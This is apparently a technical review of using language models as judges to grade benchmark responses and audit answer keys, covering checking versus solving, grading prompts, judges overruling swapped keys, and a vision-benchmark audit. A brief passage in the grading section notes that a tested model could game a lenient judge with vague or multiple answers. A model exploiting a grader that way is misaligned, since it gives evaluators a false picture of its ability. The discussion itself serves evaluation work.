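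An answer key usually comes without worked solutions, so a judge auditing it cannot be misled by a fluent argument, but it also has no reasoning to check for contradictions. Zhou and colleagues' error rates may therefore not carry over to audits. Their main result still suggests that an auditor tested on easy mistakes, such as those made by a weak model, may miss subtle ones.

### When models check worse than they solve

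In an appendix, Chandak and colleagues compare three tasks on the same questions. In picking, the model gets all the options and chooses one. In checking, it gets one option at a time and labels it correct or incorrect. In producing, it gets only the question and writes an answer, which the researchers grade against the key. They test Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro and Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH.

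Models found it much easier to pick the correct answer from a list than to check or produce one. Judging by their multiple-choice scores, 7B and 8B models seemed to have nearly mastered both benchmarks, but even the largest models, at 32B, produced correct answers only about 60% of the time. Scores for checking and producing were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking.

The checking score in this experiment is strict because a question counts only if the model accepts the correct option and rejects every wrong one. MMLU-Pro questions can have ten options. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only about 60% of ten-option questions.

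A solve-and-compare baseline solves each question once and compares its answer with every option. If its answer is correct, it judges every option correctly; otherwise, it wrongly rejects the correct option, so its strict checking score equals its solving accuracy. We would therefore expect models that check by solving to have similar scores for checking and producing answers.

Small models' lower checking scores may come from solving the question again for each option, rather than from being bad at checking. Each option appears in a separate prompt, so the model may reach a different answer each time. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over nine wrong options. If its attempts are independent, it will judge all ten options correctly only about 40% of the time. Real attempts at the same question tend to agree more than this, so solving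 it again each time would lower the score by between zero and 20 points.

A model can also have similar checking and producing scores but succeed on different questions in each task. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% at checking answers and about 52% at producing them. Scott's pi between the two sets of results was only 0.43, which at these scores means they agreed on roughly 70% of the questions.

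*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. This held across several benchmarks and model families, on tasks that included multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with many steps. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they often missed a small, local error in an otherwise correct solution. They checked more accurately when their instructions set out explicit criteria for a correct solution.

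For questions with one correct answer, the solve-and-compare baseline is at least as high as the judge's solving accuracy. A judge that scores lower is using its solving ability poorly, and might improve if it wrote down its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. This doesn't apply directly to programming, where two correct programs can look completely different.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

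The results for factual questions seem to be the opposite. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models from four families, with between 3B and 14B parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text expressed each fact in ten different sentences.

After every pass through the training text, the researchers asked each model to answer questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and to check proposed answers without a key. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of saying yes would not raise the score.

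All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could check facts well above chance but produce almost none. With more training, the checking and producing scores usually converged. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off.

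Checking caused a different problem when a fact changed. The researchers replaced the original answers in the training text with new ones and retrained the models. The models began to produce the new answers, but they accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. A judge with this problem would accept outdated answers in a key.

Commercial models showed a milder version of this effect. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models which song had held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was largest for songs that had held the position just one week before or after.

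They also tested these models on real stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made wrong candidates by changing a price by up to 2%, changing a basketball score by up to ten points, or changing two of the five lottery numbers. The table gives the averages over the three subjects. The last column is the solve-and-compare baseline, calculated here on the assumption that the model's own wrong answers never match the altered numbers (m = 0), which puts it halfway between the answering score and 100%.

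| Model | Answers correctly | Passes correct candidates | Rejects wrong candidates | Balanced checking accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

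None of the six models beats the baseline by more than about a point, and with more reasoning effort the largest margin is 3 points. The gap between GPT 5.4's accuracy at checking candidates (73%) and at answering questions (45%) therefore makes the advantage of checking look larger than it is.

The figures fit models that guess when they do not recall the answer. Suppose GPT 5.4 recalls 45% of the facts and passes two-thirds of the candidates for the rest. It would pass 82% of the correct candidates and reject 63% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the measured rates. If it were simply solving each question and comparing answers, it would pass only 45% of the correct candidates and reject nearly all the wrong ones. Guessing makes the judge more lenient but doesn't change its balanced accuracy, because it raises the pass rate equally for correct and wrong candidates.

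Refusals may have made the baseline too low. Some of the models declined to answer questions about prices, scores or lottery numbers, but none declined to check a candidate answer, so their answering scores may understate what they remember. Gemini 3 Flash never refused, and its checking score was 1 point above the baseline.

More reasoning effort often made the GPT models more likely to accept a candidate. For GPT 5.4 mini, raising the effort from low to medium increased the share of correct candidates it passed from 71% to 91%, but reduced the share of wrong ones it rejected from 54% to 43%. That makes medium effort worse for an audit that aims to find faulty keys.

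Basketball games from around 2013 give better evidence of a real advantage. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of them. When checking, it passed 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84% against a baseline of 75%. Partial memory could explain this, because a model with only a rough memory of the final score cannot state it exactly but can often reject one that is eight points out. Partial memory would help less with a key that was wrong by a single point.

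### Do the findings on recall conflict?

Lu and colleagues found that recall tasks gain little from checking, while Davidson and colleagues describe models that check facts much better than they produce them. Some of this disagreement comes from their different measures. Davidson and colleagues compare checking accuracy with answering accuracy, so a judge that guesses at random will check 50% of candidates correctly even if it cannot answer a single question. On Lu and colleagues' measure, verifier gain, the same judge would score zero. Davidson and colleagues also report a checking score that corrects for this by subtracting what a judge could score by always giving the more likely verdict.

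But the choice of measure is only part of the explanation. If GPT 5.4's average rates in the table all came from a single set of questions, a solver accuracy of 45%, a true accept rate of 82% and a false accept rate of 36% would give a precision of 65%. The verifier gain would be 20 points, which is far from negligible.

The choice of wrong candidates probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues altered the correct numbers, whereas Lu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made. If a model recalls a score incorrectly and then checks its own answer, the same error may lead it to accept that answer. If GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of its own wrong answers, the same share as for correct ones, the 20-point gain would disappear. A direct test would give the same judge both kinds of wrong candidate for the same facts.

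Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation for results like these. Song and colleagues had found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. In the training experiments, the gap appeared only when a model had seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. A benchmark made up mostly of very familiar facts would show little gap because models can both produce and check the answers, and so would one made up mostly of very obscure facts, because models can do neither. This could also apply to some of Lu and colleagues' questions, but they did not measure how often their models had seen the relevant facts.

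The practical issue for benchmark builders is where the errors in a key come from. Altered numbers represent typing mistakes reasonably well, but they poorly represent the errors in a key that repeats a common misconception or that another language model wrote.

### Answers that cannot have a key

All these experiments use questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Davidson and colleagues separate factual and computational checking from aesthetic judgement, such as recognising good prose without being able to write it. Language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they cannot match its quality, which looks like a case of checking being easier than answering. But no answer key can show that the preference is correct. Researchers can measure how often a judge agrees with particular people, but they cannot calculate its false accept rate until they decide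 whose preferences to use as the standard.

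## Grading responses against the key

The experiments in the last section hid the key from the judge. A builder who trusts the key can show it to the judge, which makes the task easier. With the key, recent models grade short answers about as reliably as people do. The models make more mistakes with equations and lists, and some ignore a key that contradicts what they learned in training.

### The procedure

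Grading against the key works only if every correct response agrees with the key. The builder therefore first keeps only questions that have one specific answer, or lists every valid answer in the key. Many multiple-choice questions don't have a specific answer once their options are removed. For example, "Which of these animals is a mammal?" can't be answered without the list. "Name a noble gas" has several answers, but can stay if the key lists all the noble gases.

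A model can help select the questions, but people need to check its choices. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro from 1 to 10 on whether they could be answered without the multiple-choice options. About 5,500 scored 8 or more. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 800, and both judged only 493 to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer. The selection also changed what the benchmark covered. Questions with numerical answers usually remained, while the number of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply.

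If a key contains several items, the judge must be told whether a response has to give all of them or just one. One common cause of grading errors, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a judge requires every alternative in the key when any one would do.

Next, a program compares each response with the key and accepts the obvious matches. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how far a program can get on its own. They collected 1,000 questions from 41 sources and paired each with one correct and one wrong response, written by a range of models. At least two people labelled every response. A grader that tossed a coin would therefore score 50%. The table compares math-verify, a widely used program for matching mathematical answers, with a language model that also had the key:

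| Type of answer | math-verify | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| Expression | 75.6% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| Text | 51.6% | 92.6% |

The program is useful for numbers and formulas but hardly better than chance on text, which it wasn't designed for. A builder should therefore use it only to accept responses, and send any it doesn't match to the judge.

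The judge then receives the question, the key and the response, though it usually needs only the response's final answer. Chandak and colleagues told the models being tested to put their final answer between two tags and graded only that, which also keeps the judge from seeing a persuasive but faulty derivation.

The judge's verdict needs a fixed format, such as a single word on the last line, so that a program can read it. The builder should decide in advance how to score a response if the judge's verdict doesn't follow the format. Counting these cases as wrong answers would penalise the tested model for the judge's failure.

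The builder grades every model with the same judge version, settings and prompt. Chandak and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output and reduces variation between runs. They recommend a judge with public weights, because a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. When they graded the same responses with three judges, the ranking of the tested models changed slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. They also saw no sign that these judges favoured their own answers.

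The prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues tested two prompts on a set of difficult grading cases, and Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy was 78.5% with one and about 63% with the other. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy changed much less, from 81.8% to 78.6%.

### A prompt and three hard cases

Here is a short grading prompt that covers the usual difficulties:

```
Decide whether the response gives the same answer as the key.

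Question: {question}
Key: {key}
Response: {final answer}

Treat the key as correct, even if you disagree with it.
Do not solve the question yourself.

- Ignore differences in wording, notation, order and units,
  unless the question asks for a particular form.
- Measured or calculated quantities may differ by up to 1%.
  Years, counts and exact values must be equal.
- The response must give everything the question asks for.
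  It may leave out extra details that appear only in the key.
- If the key lists alternatives, one of them is enough.
- If the response offers competing answers, it does not match,
  even if one of them agrees with the key.

You may explain your reasoning. End with one line containing
only MATCH, NO MATCH or UNCLEAR.
```

A person should read the cases marked UNCLEAR. The line about years is needed because a percentage tolerance makes no sense for dates. If the key is 1743 and the response is 1750, the difference is 0.4%, so a judge that applied a 1% rule to every number would accept the wrong year.

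Suppose a question asks how much energy a 2-kilowatt heater uses in three hours, the key is 6 kWh, and the response is 21.6 MJ. The verdict should be MATCH, because one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules and the amounts are therefore equal. A program that compares only the numbers would fail this response. A response of 22 MJ should fail because it is about 1.9% too high. If the question had asked for the answer in kilowatt-hours, 21.6 MJ would also fail, but a bare "6" should pass because the question supplies the unit.

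Even widely used prompts can be inconsistent on such points. Lee and colleagues reproduce the grading prompt of SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. The prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so 124,000 and 115,000 both pass when the key is "120k", though both would fail under a 1% rule. But one of the prompt's examples accepts a height of 1.75 when the key is 1.73 m, on the grounds that the question already specifies metres. Thatıjustifies the missing unit but not the wrong last figure.

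Suppose a question asks which two gases make up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the key is "nitrogen (78%) and oxygen (21%)". The response "nitrogen" is only partly correct, so the verdict is NO MATCH. "Nitrogen and oxygen" should pass, because the question doesn't ask for the percentages. The SimpleQA prompt also allows a response to omit details the question doesn't ask for. Chandak and colleagues' prompt requires the response to cover everything in the key, so a strict judge following it would fail "nitrogen and oxygen". Their rule works only if the keys contain nothing unnecessary. A builder who wants to give partial credit can split the question in two, which is easier to reproduce than asking a judge to award half a mark.

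The key for the nitrogen item from MMLU-Pro is 0 J/K. The response "either 0 or 2.89 J/K" gets the verdict NO MATCH because it doesn't choose between the two answers. The response "0 J/K in total, although the gas alone gains 2.89 J/K" should pass because only the first number answers the question. A hedged response such as "probably 0 J/K" should also pass because it gives only one answer.

Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers". A lenient judge could accept "either 0 or 2.89 J/K" on this basis. Chandak and colleagues did not test models that deliberately give vague or multiple answers. A benchmark that accepts such answers is easy to exploit, because the response "yes or no" contains the key to any yes-or-no question.

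### Agreement with people

To test judges as graders, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest questions in MATH without seeing any options. They used math-verify's verdicts on these responses as the standard, and used Scott's pi to measure how closely other ways of scoring the model agreed with it.

| Way of scoring | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 grades the response, with the key | 0.98 |
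| Qwen3 1.7B grades the response, with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 grades the response, without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chooses from a list of options | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B's most probable option, with no list in the prompt | 0.07 |

The two DeepSeek v3 rows show the effect of the key most clearly, because the judge and the responses are the same. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 52% of the questions correctly, so two graders would agree on about half of the responses by chance. DeepSeek v3's pi of 0.72 without the key therefore corresponds to about 86% raw agreement with the standard, and its pi of 0.98 with the key to about 99%. With the key, Qwen3 1.7B did almost as well as DeepSeek v3, although it has 1.7 billion parameters and DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion.

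Multiple choice did poorly because picking out the right answer is easier than producing it. The figures imply that the model's results with and without the options agreed on only about two-thirds of the questions. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with the options and wrong without them.

MATH answers are short numbers and formulas, which a program can also grade. To see whether the results held for answers in words, Chandak and colleagues graded responses to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of the 800 sampled MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, for a total of 1,592 responses.

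Two of the researchers graded the responses independently. They used a five-point scale to rate whether the response matched the key and whether the question was specific enough and had only one correct answer. They could search the web and use a calculator, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question with its four responses. The comparison with model judges covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered suitable.

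When given the key, the larger recent judges agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the key did much worse, and more than 80% of the mistakes made by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were false accepts.

This is a share of the judge's errors, not the false accept rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 15 mistakes, 12 of them false accepts. The judge has passed 12 of the 40 wrong answers, or 30%, and failed 3 of the 60 correct ones, or 5%. A judge like this makes models look better than they are. Chandak and colleagues suggest that judges without a key often accept answers that look right without examining them closely.

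Some of these false accepts may not be mistakes. The human graders were not experts in every subject, so they compared responses with the key without checking the key itself. If a key was wrong and a judge that had not seen it accepted the correct answer, the study would count that as a false accept. The study therefore shows that judges can apply a key as people do, but it does not show how often the key is right.

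Scores on the suitable GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20% when models had to write an answer instead of choosing from options, and the best model tested reached only 60%. The models' ranking also changed. Grading did not make the evaluation more expensive, because most of the cost comes from the tested model's own output, and models write more when they see options. On the nitrogen item, one model calculated 2.88 J/K, did not find it among the options and chose 3.2 J/K as the nearest.

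Chandak and colleagues warn that individual human verdicts may be wrong because some questions required expertise. Their results apply only to questions with one correct answer, however it is worded. For translation, summaries, proofs and programs, they suggest other methods, such as running the program or giving the judge a list of criteria. They did not test models that try to fool the judge, so they recommend also reporting a multiple-choice score. A model that does well only when another model grades it would then look suspicious.

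### How much the key helps

Yan and colleagues repeated their test after removing the key from the judge's prompt:

| Judge | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% |

Qwen3-235B made more than three times as many grading mistakes without the answer key as with it. Even Qwen3-1.7B with the key was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it, although the larger model has more than 100 times as many parameters. The key did not help Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below chance with or without it. Even with the key, a judge needs some ability to follow instructions and compare answers.

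Newer models also benefit from the key. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on 316 items from VerifyBench with long responses. They also tried adding a rubric, a written list of grading criteria.

| Judge | Without the key | With the key | With the key and a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
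| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 89.2% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.9% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7% | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| Average of all eight judges tested | 54.9% | 81.7% | 78.4% |

Of the eight judges, GPT-5.2 was the best without the answer key but only average with it. Solving a problem and comparing two answers seem to be partly separate abilities, so the model with the best benchmark scores may not be the best grader. All eight did worse with a rubric and the key than with the key alone.

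This test is not comparable with the one in the previous table, so the lower scores here do not show that these newer judges are worse than the older ones. With the key, GPT-4o-mini scored 92.9% in Yan and colleagues' test and 79.8% in this one. One likely reason is that the responses here are long, averaging about 3,000 tokens (units of text), and judges without the key generally became less accurate as responses got longer. Chen and colleagues also counted a verdict as wrong if the judge refused to answer or the prompt was too long for it. Builders can avoid much of this difficulty by extracting the final answer first.

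### Answers that are hard to compare

Yan and colleagues broke their results down by the form of the answer. GPT-4o correctly graded 94.8% of responses with numerical answers, but only 87.1% when the answer contained several numbers. It correctly graded 90.2% of responses with expressions overall, but only 78.1% of those with equations. The groups with several numbers and with equations have just over 60 responses each, so their exact percentages are uncertain. Judges often marked a list wrong because its values were in a different order from the key, even when the order did not matter. They also marked formulas wrong that would have matched the key after simplification.

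For a harder test, VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers had five judges grade about 1.45 million responses and looked for responses on which two judges disagreed with the other three. People then labelled a sample, leaving 1,000 responses. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and math-verify scored 76.0%. Both scores are within about five points of the 70.9% that a program would get by failing every response, since 709 of the 1,000 are wrong. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%.

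The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the cases. On each item, at least two of the five judges must have been wrong, so the judges' average accuracy at the time of selection could not have been above 60%. VerifyBench-Hard is useful for comparing other judges on disputed cases, but it does not show how often a judge will be wrong on an ordinary benchmark.

Liu and colleagues used a similar method for VerifierBench, the test that accompanies their grading model, CompassVerifier. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. They removed those on which three smaller judges agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict with several prompts. People labelled the rest, and most of the difficult cases went into the test. The researchers left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers without a clear tolerance.

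They report F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. On mathematics, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.9% but an F1 of only 34.9%. If the share of correct responses in mathematics was about the same as in the whole test, GPT-4o accepted only about a quarter of the correct ones. Accuracy alone would not show how strict it was.

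Multiple-choice answers were the easiest for the judges to grade, and the hardest were formulas, multi-part questions and sequences, where every element has to match. On sequences, none of the models that Liu and colleagues compared with the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier had an F1 above 40%. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which probably made the longer comparisons harder.

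CompassVerifier's training addresses these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the formulas in answer keys in equivalent forms, and used an algebra program to confirm they were equal. They also had experts review 5,000 graded responses, grouped the mistakes into more than 20 types, and wrote new training examples for each. With both additions, the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 rose from 79.8% to 83.4%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 87.7%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4.1.

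Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because CompassVerifier was trained on responses selected by the same process. In Yan and colleagues' tests, which it was not built for, its largest version tied with gpt-oss-120b at 87.9% on the hard cases. On the ordinary cases it scored 92.6%, below Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. A specialised grader is therefore worth trying for formulas or unusual answer formats, but a general model may do just as well on ordinary questions.

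### When the judge overrules the key

In all these tests the keys were meant to be true. Lee and colleagues replaced true keys with false ones to find out whether judges follow the key or grade partly from memory. They took questions from NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). In a random swap, the new key was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the key for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might give, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of.

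Each question had two prepared responses, one giving the answer in the original key and one giving the answer that replaced it in the swapped key. The judge graded both responses against the original key and then against the swapped one. This takes no knowledge of the subject, because the judge only has to pass the response that matches the key and fail the other. If the judge follows the key, its accuracy should not change after the swap.

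Thirteen judges took the test. These are the results for four of them on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy, original keys | Accuracy, swapped keys | Passes responses that match the swapped key | Fails responses that give the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
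| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The last two columns show results with swapped keys, and a judge that follows the key would score 100% in both. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.8% because it marked nearly every response wrong, not because it guessed. It rejected 86% of the responses that matched the swapped key, apparently because they were false, and most of the original answers because they did not match. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B made the opposite mistake more often. It usually passed responses that matched the swapped key, but it also passed about a quarter of those that gave the original answer.

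In one example of the first kind of error, a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* had "Bing Russell" as both the swapped key and the response. GPT-4o, asked to reason before grading, called the key incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the true answer and marked the response wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge had overridden the key with its own knowledge.

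Other results also suggest that the judge's knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. In FreshQA, it was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

The drop was usually smaller when the wrong answer swapped into the key was plausible. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and Qwen-3-30B from 91.7% to 72.6%. These results are more relevant to real benchmarks, because an error in a real key is more likely to be a plausible answer than an unrelated one.

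A further experiment suggests that judges can follow a key they would not have given themselves. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. On NQ-Open, accuracy was nearly the same with either key. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges grade well when the key agrees with their knowledge. But the judge applied the original key about as well, even though it contradicted the judge's own answer. Judges may overrule a key only when they are fairly sure it is wrong. If so, they would tend to follow the key on difficult benchmarks, where they often do not know the answer.

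### Is this a fundamental limit?

Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of model judges, partly because changes to the prompt did not remove it. They tried four changes. One told the judge to grade only from the key and not to use outside knowledge. Another added worked examples with swapped keys. The third asked the judge to reason before its verdict, and the fourth also took a majority vote over several attempts. The table gives the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, in percentage points, so a smaller number is better:

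| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason first, then majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped on every set of questions, which is a reason to include one in a grading prompt, but most of the problem remained. Reasoning improved grading on plausible swaps but made it much worse on random swaps in SciQ, perhaps because it gave GPT-4o more opportunity to notice that the key was absurd.

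The prompt changes did not fix the problem in GPT-4o, the only judge on which the researchers tested them. Results for other models suggest that the problem is not inherent to model judges. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on SciQ with random swaps, and no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets with either kind of swap.

The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and the reasoning version lost 13.8, so training a model to reason may help in a way that asking GPT-4o to reason did not. This training is not enough by itself, because the reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen-3-4B still lost 40.0 points. Size alone is not enough either, since Llama-3.3-70B lost 59.8 points, more than the 48.0 lost by Llama-3.1-8B.

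On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.2% of responses that gave the original answer when the key had been swapped for a different one. It also passed 4.8% of false responses when the key was the original answer, so only part of its error rate comes from overruling swapped keys.

For most items in a sound benchmark, the judge's knowledge agrees with the key, so the problem doesn't arise. It matters more when the answers have changed since the judge was trained, or when a benchmark deliberately asks about an imaginary world. It can also arise when the key is correct but surprising. A judge confident that the nitrogen item's answer is 2.89 J/K might fail a response of 0, even though the key and the response are both right.

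A judge that overrules a wrong key may give the tested model the mark it deserves, but the score then no longer measures agreement with the key, and the error in the key is harder to notice because correct responses keep passing. It is better for the judge to apply the key consistently and for someone to correct the key separately.

Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples in which the key contradicts their knowledge, but they did not test this. A builder can more easily repeat their experiment on a small scale before choosing a judge. For about 50 items, the builder replaces the key with a plausible wrong answer and has the judge grade two responses, one that matches the replacement and one that gives the original answer. A judge that marks many of the matching responses wrong, or many of the original answers right, is grading partly from memory.

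## Checking whether the answer key is right

Few benchmark builders can check every answer in a key by hand, so an audit usually starts by having several models answer the questions. When the models disagree with the key, the fault could lie in the key, the question, the grading or the models. A judge or a group of experts then decides which it is.

### An audit by a judge alone

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *DatBench* at the company DatologyAI from 33 existing datasets, with about 470,000 questions about images. The datasets cover nine abilities, including reading charts, counting objects and spatial reasoning. Checking the answer key was one of several cleaning steps. The researchers also rewrote many multiple-choice questions as free-form ones and removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image.

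For the audit, the researchers tested 27 vision-language models, each with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and flagged every item that all 27 got wrong, reasoning that such an item is either faulty or very hard. They then showed GPT-5.2 the image, question and answer key for each flagged item, and removed the item if GPT-5.2 marked it as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, or its image as too low in resolution. They expected a strong model to do this well because four papers they cite suggest that models check answers much better than they produce them.

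The table gives the results for some of the datasets. The bottom row adds up the published figures for all of them.

| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Removed | Share of flagged items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 49% |
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 48% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 86% |
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 86% |
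| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 100,424 | 6,068 | 5,531 | 91% |
| All datasets | 470,325 | 20,408 | 14,514 | 71% |

Spatial reasoning had the highest removal rate of any ability, at 42.07%. The paper's tables show that this is the combined rate for the two MME-RealWorld sets and a smaller dataset, RealWorldQA, which together lost 3,560 of 8,462 items. The introduction gives 42.07% as the rate for the autonomous driving questions alone, but that rate was 43.9%.

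Joshi and colleagues attribute the high spatial rate mainly to low image resolution, but by their own counts, GPT-5.2 marked only 50% of the 3,560 removed items as too low in resolution, compared with 92% as ambiguous and 74% as having a wrong key. The causes are hard to separate because an item could receive more than one mark, and a blurred image can also make a question ambiguous.

The scoring may explain why the models failed so many driving questions, which stayed in multiple-choice form. When a question couldn't be answered without its options, the researchers rotated the options and gave credit only if the model chose the right one every time. If 27 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would miss a given question about 0.04% of the time under ordinary scoring, but about 90% of the time if each had to guess correctly in all four rotations. Under the stricter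 rule, the models may all fail a question only because they are guessing, so unanimous failure is weaker evidence of a faulty item.

### The judge's instructions

Joshi and colleagues tell the judge that none of the current state-of-the-art models answered the question correctly, and ask it to decide whether the task is hard or the key is flawed. This exaggerates the evidence, because all 27 models they used were small and GPT-5.2 was not among them. Of the 27, 21 came from two families, Qwen and InternVL, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

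A judge that accepts this statement has more reason to favor its own answer over the key. It will then miss fewer wrong keys, but it will also discard more sound items when its own answer is mistaken. For example, if the small models and the judge all left out the surroundings in the nitrogen item, the small models' failure would seem to confirm that the correct key was wrong.

The researchers also instruct the judge to mark the key as invalid when in doubt. They explain in the prompt that they would rather discard a valid hard item than keep a bad one. Suppose the judge receives 1,000 flagged items, of which 200 are faulty, and sorts them like this:

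| Judge's opinion | Faulty items | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Sure the item is faulty | 120 | 20 |
| In doubt | 60 | 200 |
| Sure the item is sound | 20 | 580 |

If the judge keeps the doubtful items, it misses 80 errors and removes 20 sound items. If it removes them, it misses only 20 errors but removes 220 sound items, more than half of the 400 it removes in total. The instruction has the greatest effect on questions the judge cannot solve, because it is most likely to mark those as doubtful.

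This can be a sensible policy for a large dataset. VQA-v2, a set of 214,354 questions about photographs, can lose some valid ones without much harm. MMMU-Pro is much smaller and lost almost a quarter of its items. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may mistake specialised but valid reasoning for a fault, and accept that they may lose some valid hard items.

The judge should also use the mark for a wrong key if the image is missing or unreadable, if the question asks about something that isn't in the image, or if several answers are valid and the key accepts only one phrasing. The published counts of "incorrect" items therefore include all of these problems, not just wrong keys. A more flexible grader might be enough to fix some of the phrasing problems.

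The verdict's format makes it harder to check. The judge gives its three true-or-false marks and then a one-sentence reason. Unless GPT-5.2 reasons before it replies, that sentence can only justify marks the model has already given. The prompt also doesn't require the judge to give its own answer, so a reviewer can't easily see whether it solved the question correctly, and the builder gets no suggested correction.

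### What the removal figures leave open

Neither the main text nor the appendices of *DatBench* report a human check of GPT-5.2's verdicts. The paper shows some examples of removed items, but these don't provide an error rate. The 420 removals from MMMU-Pro could come from very different numbers of faulty items. The table assumes that the judge missed 10% of the faulty items it saw:

| Faulty items among the 855 flagged | Faulty items removed | Sound items removed | Wrongful discards, as a share of sound flagged items |
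|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 13% |
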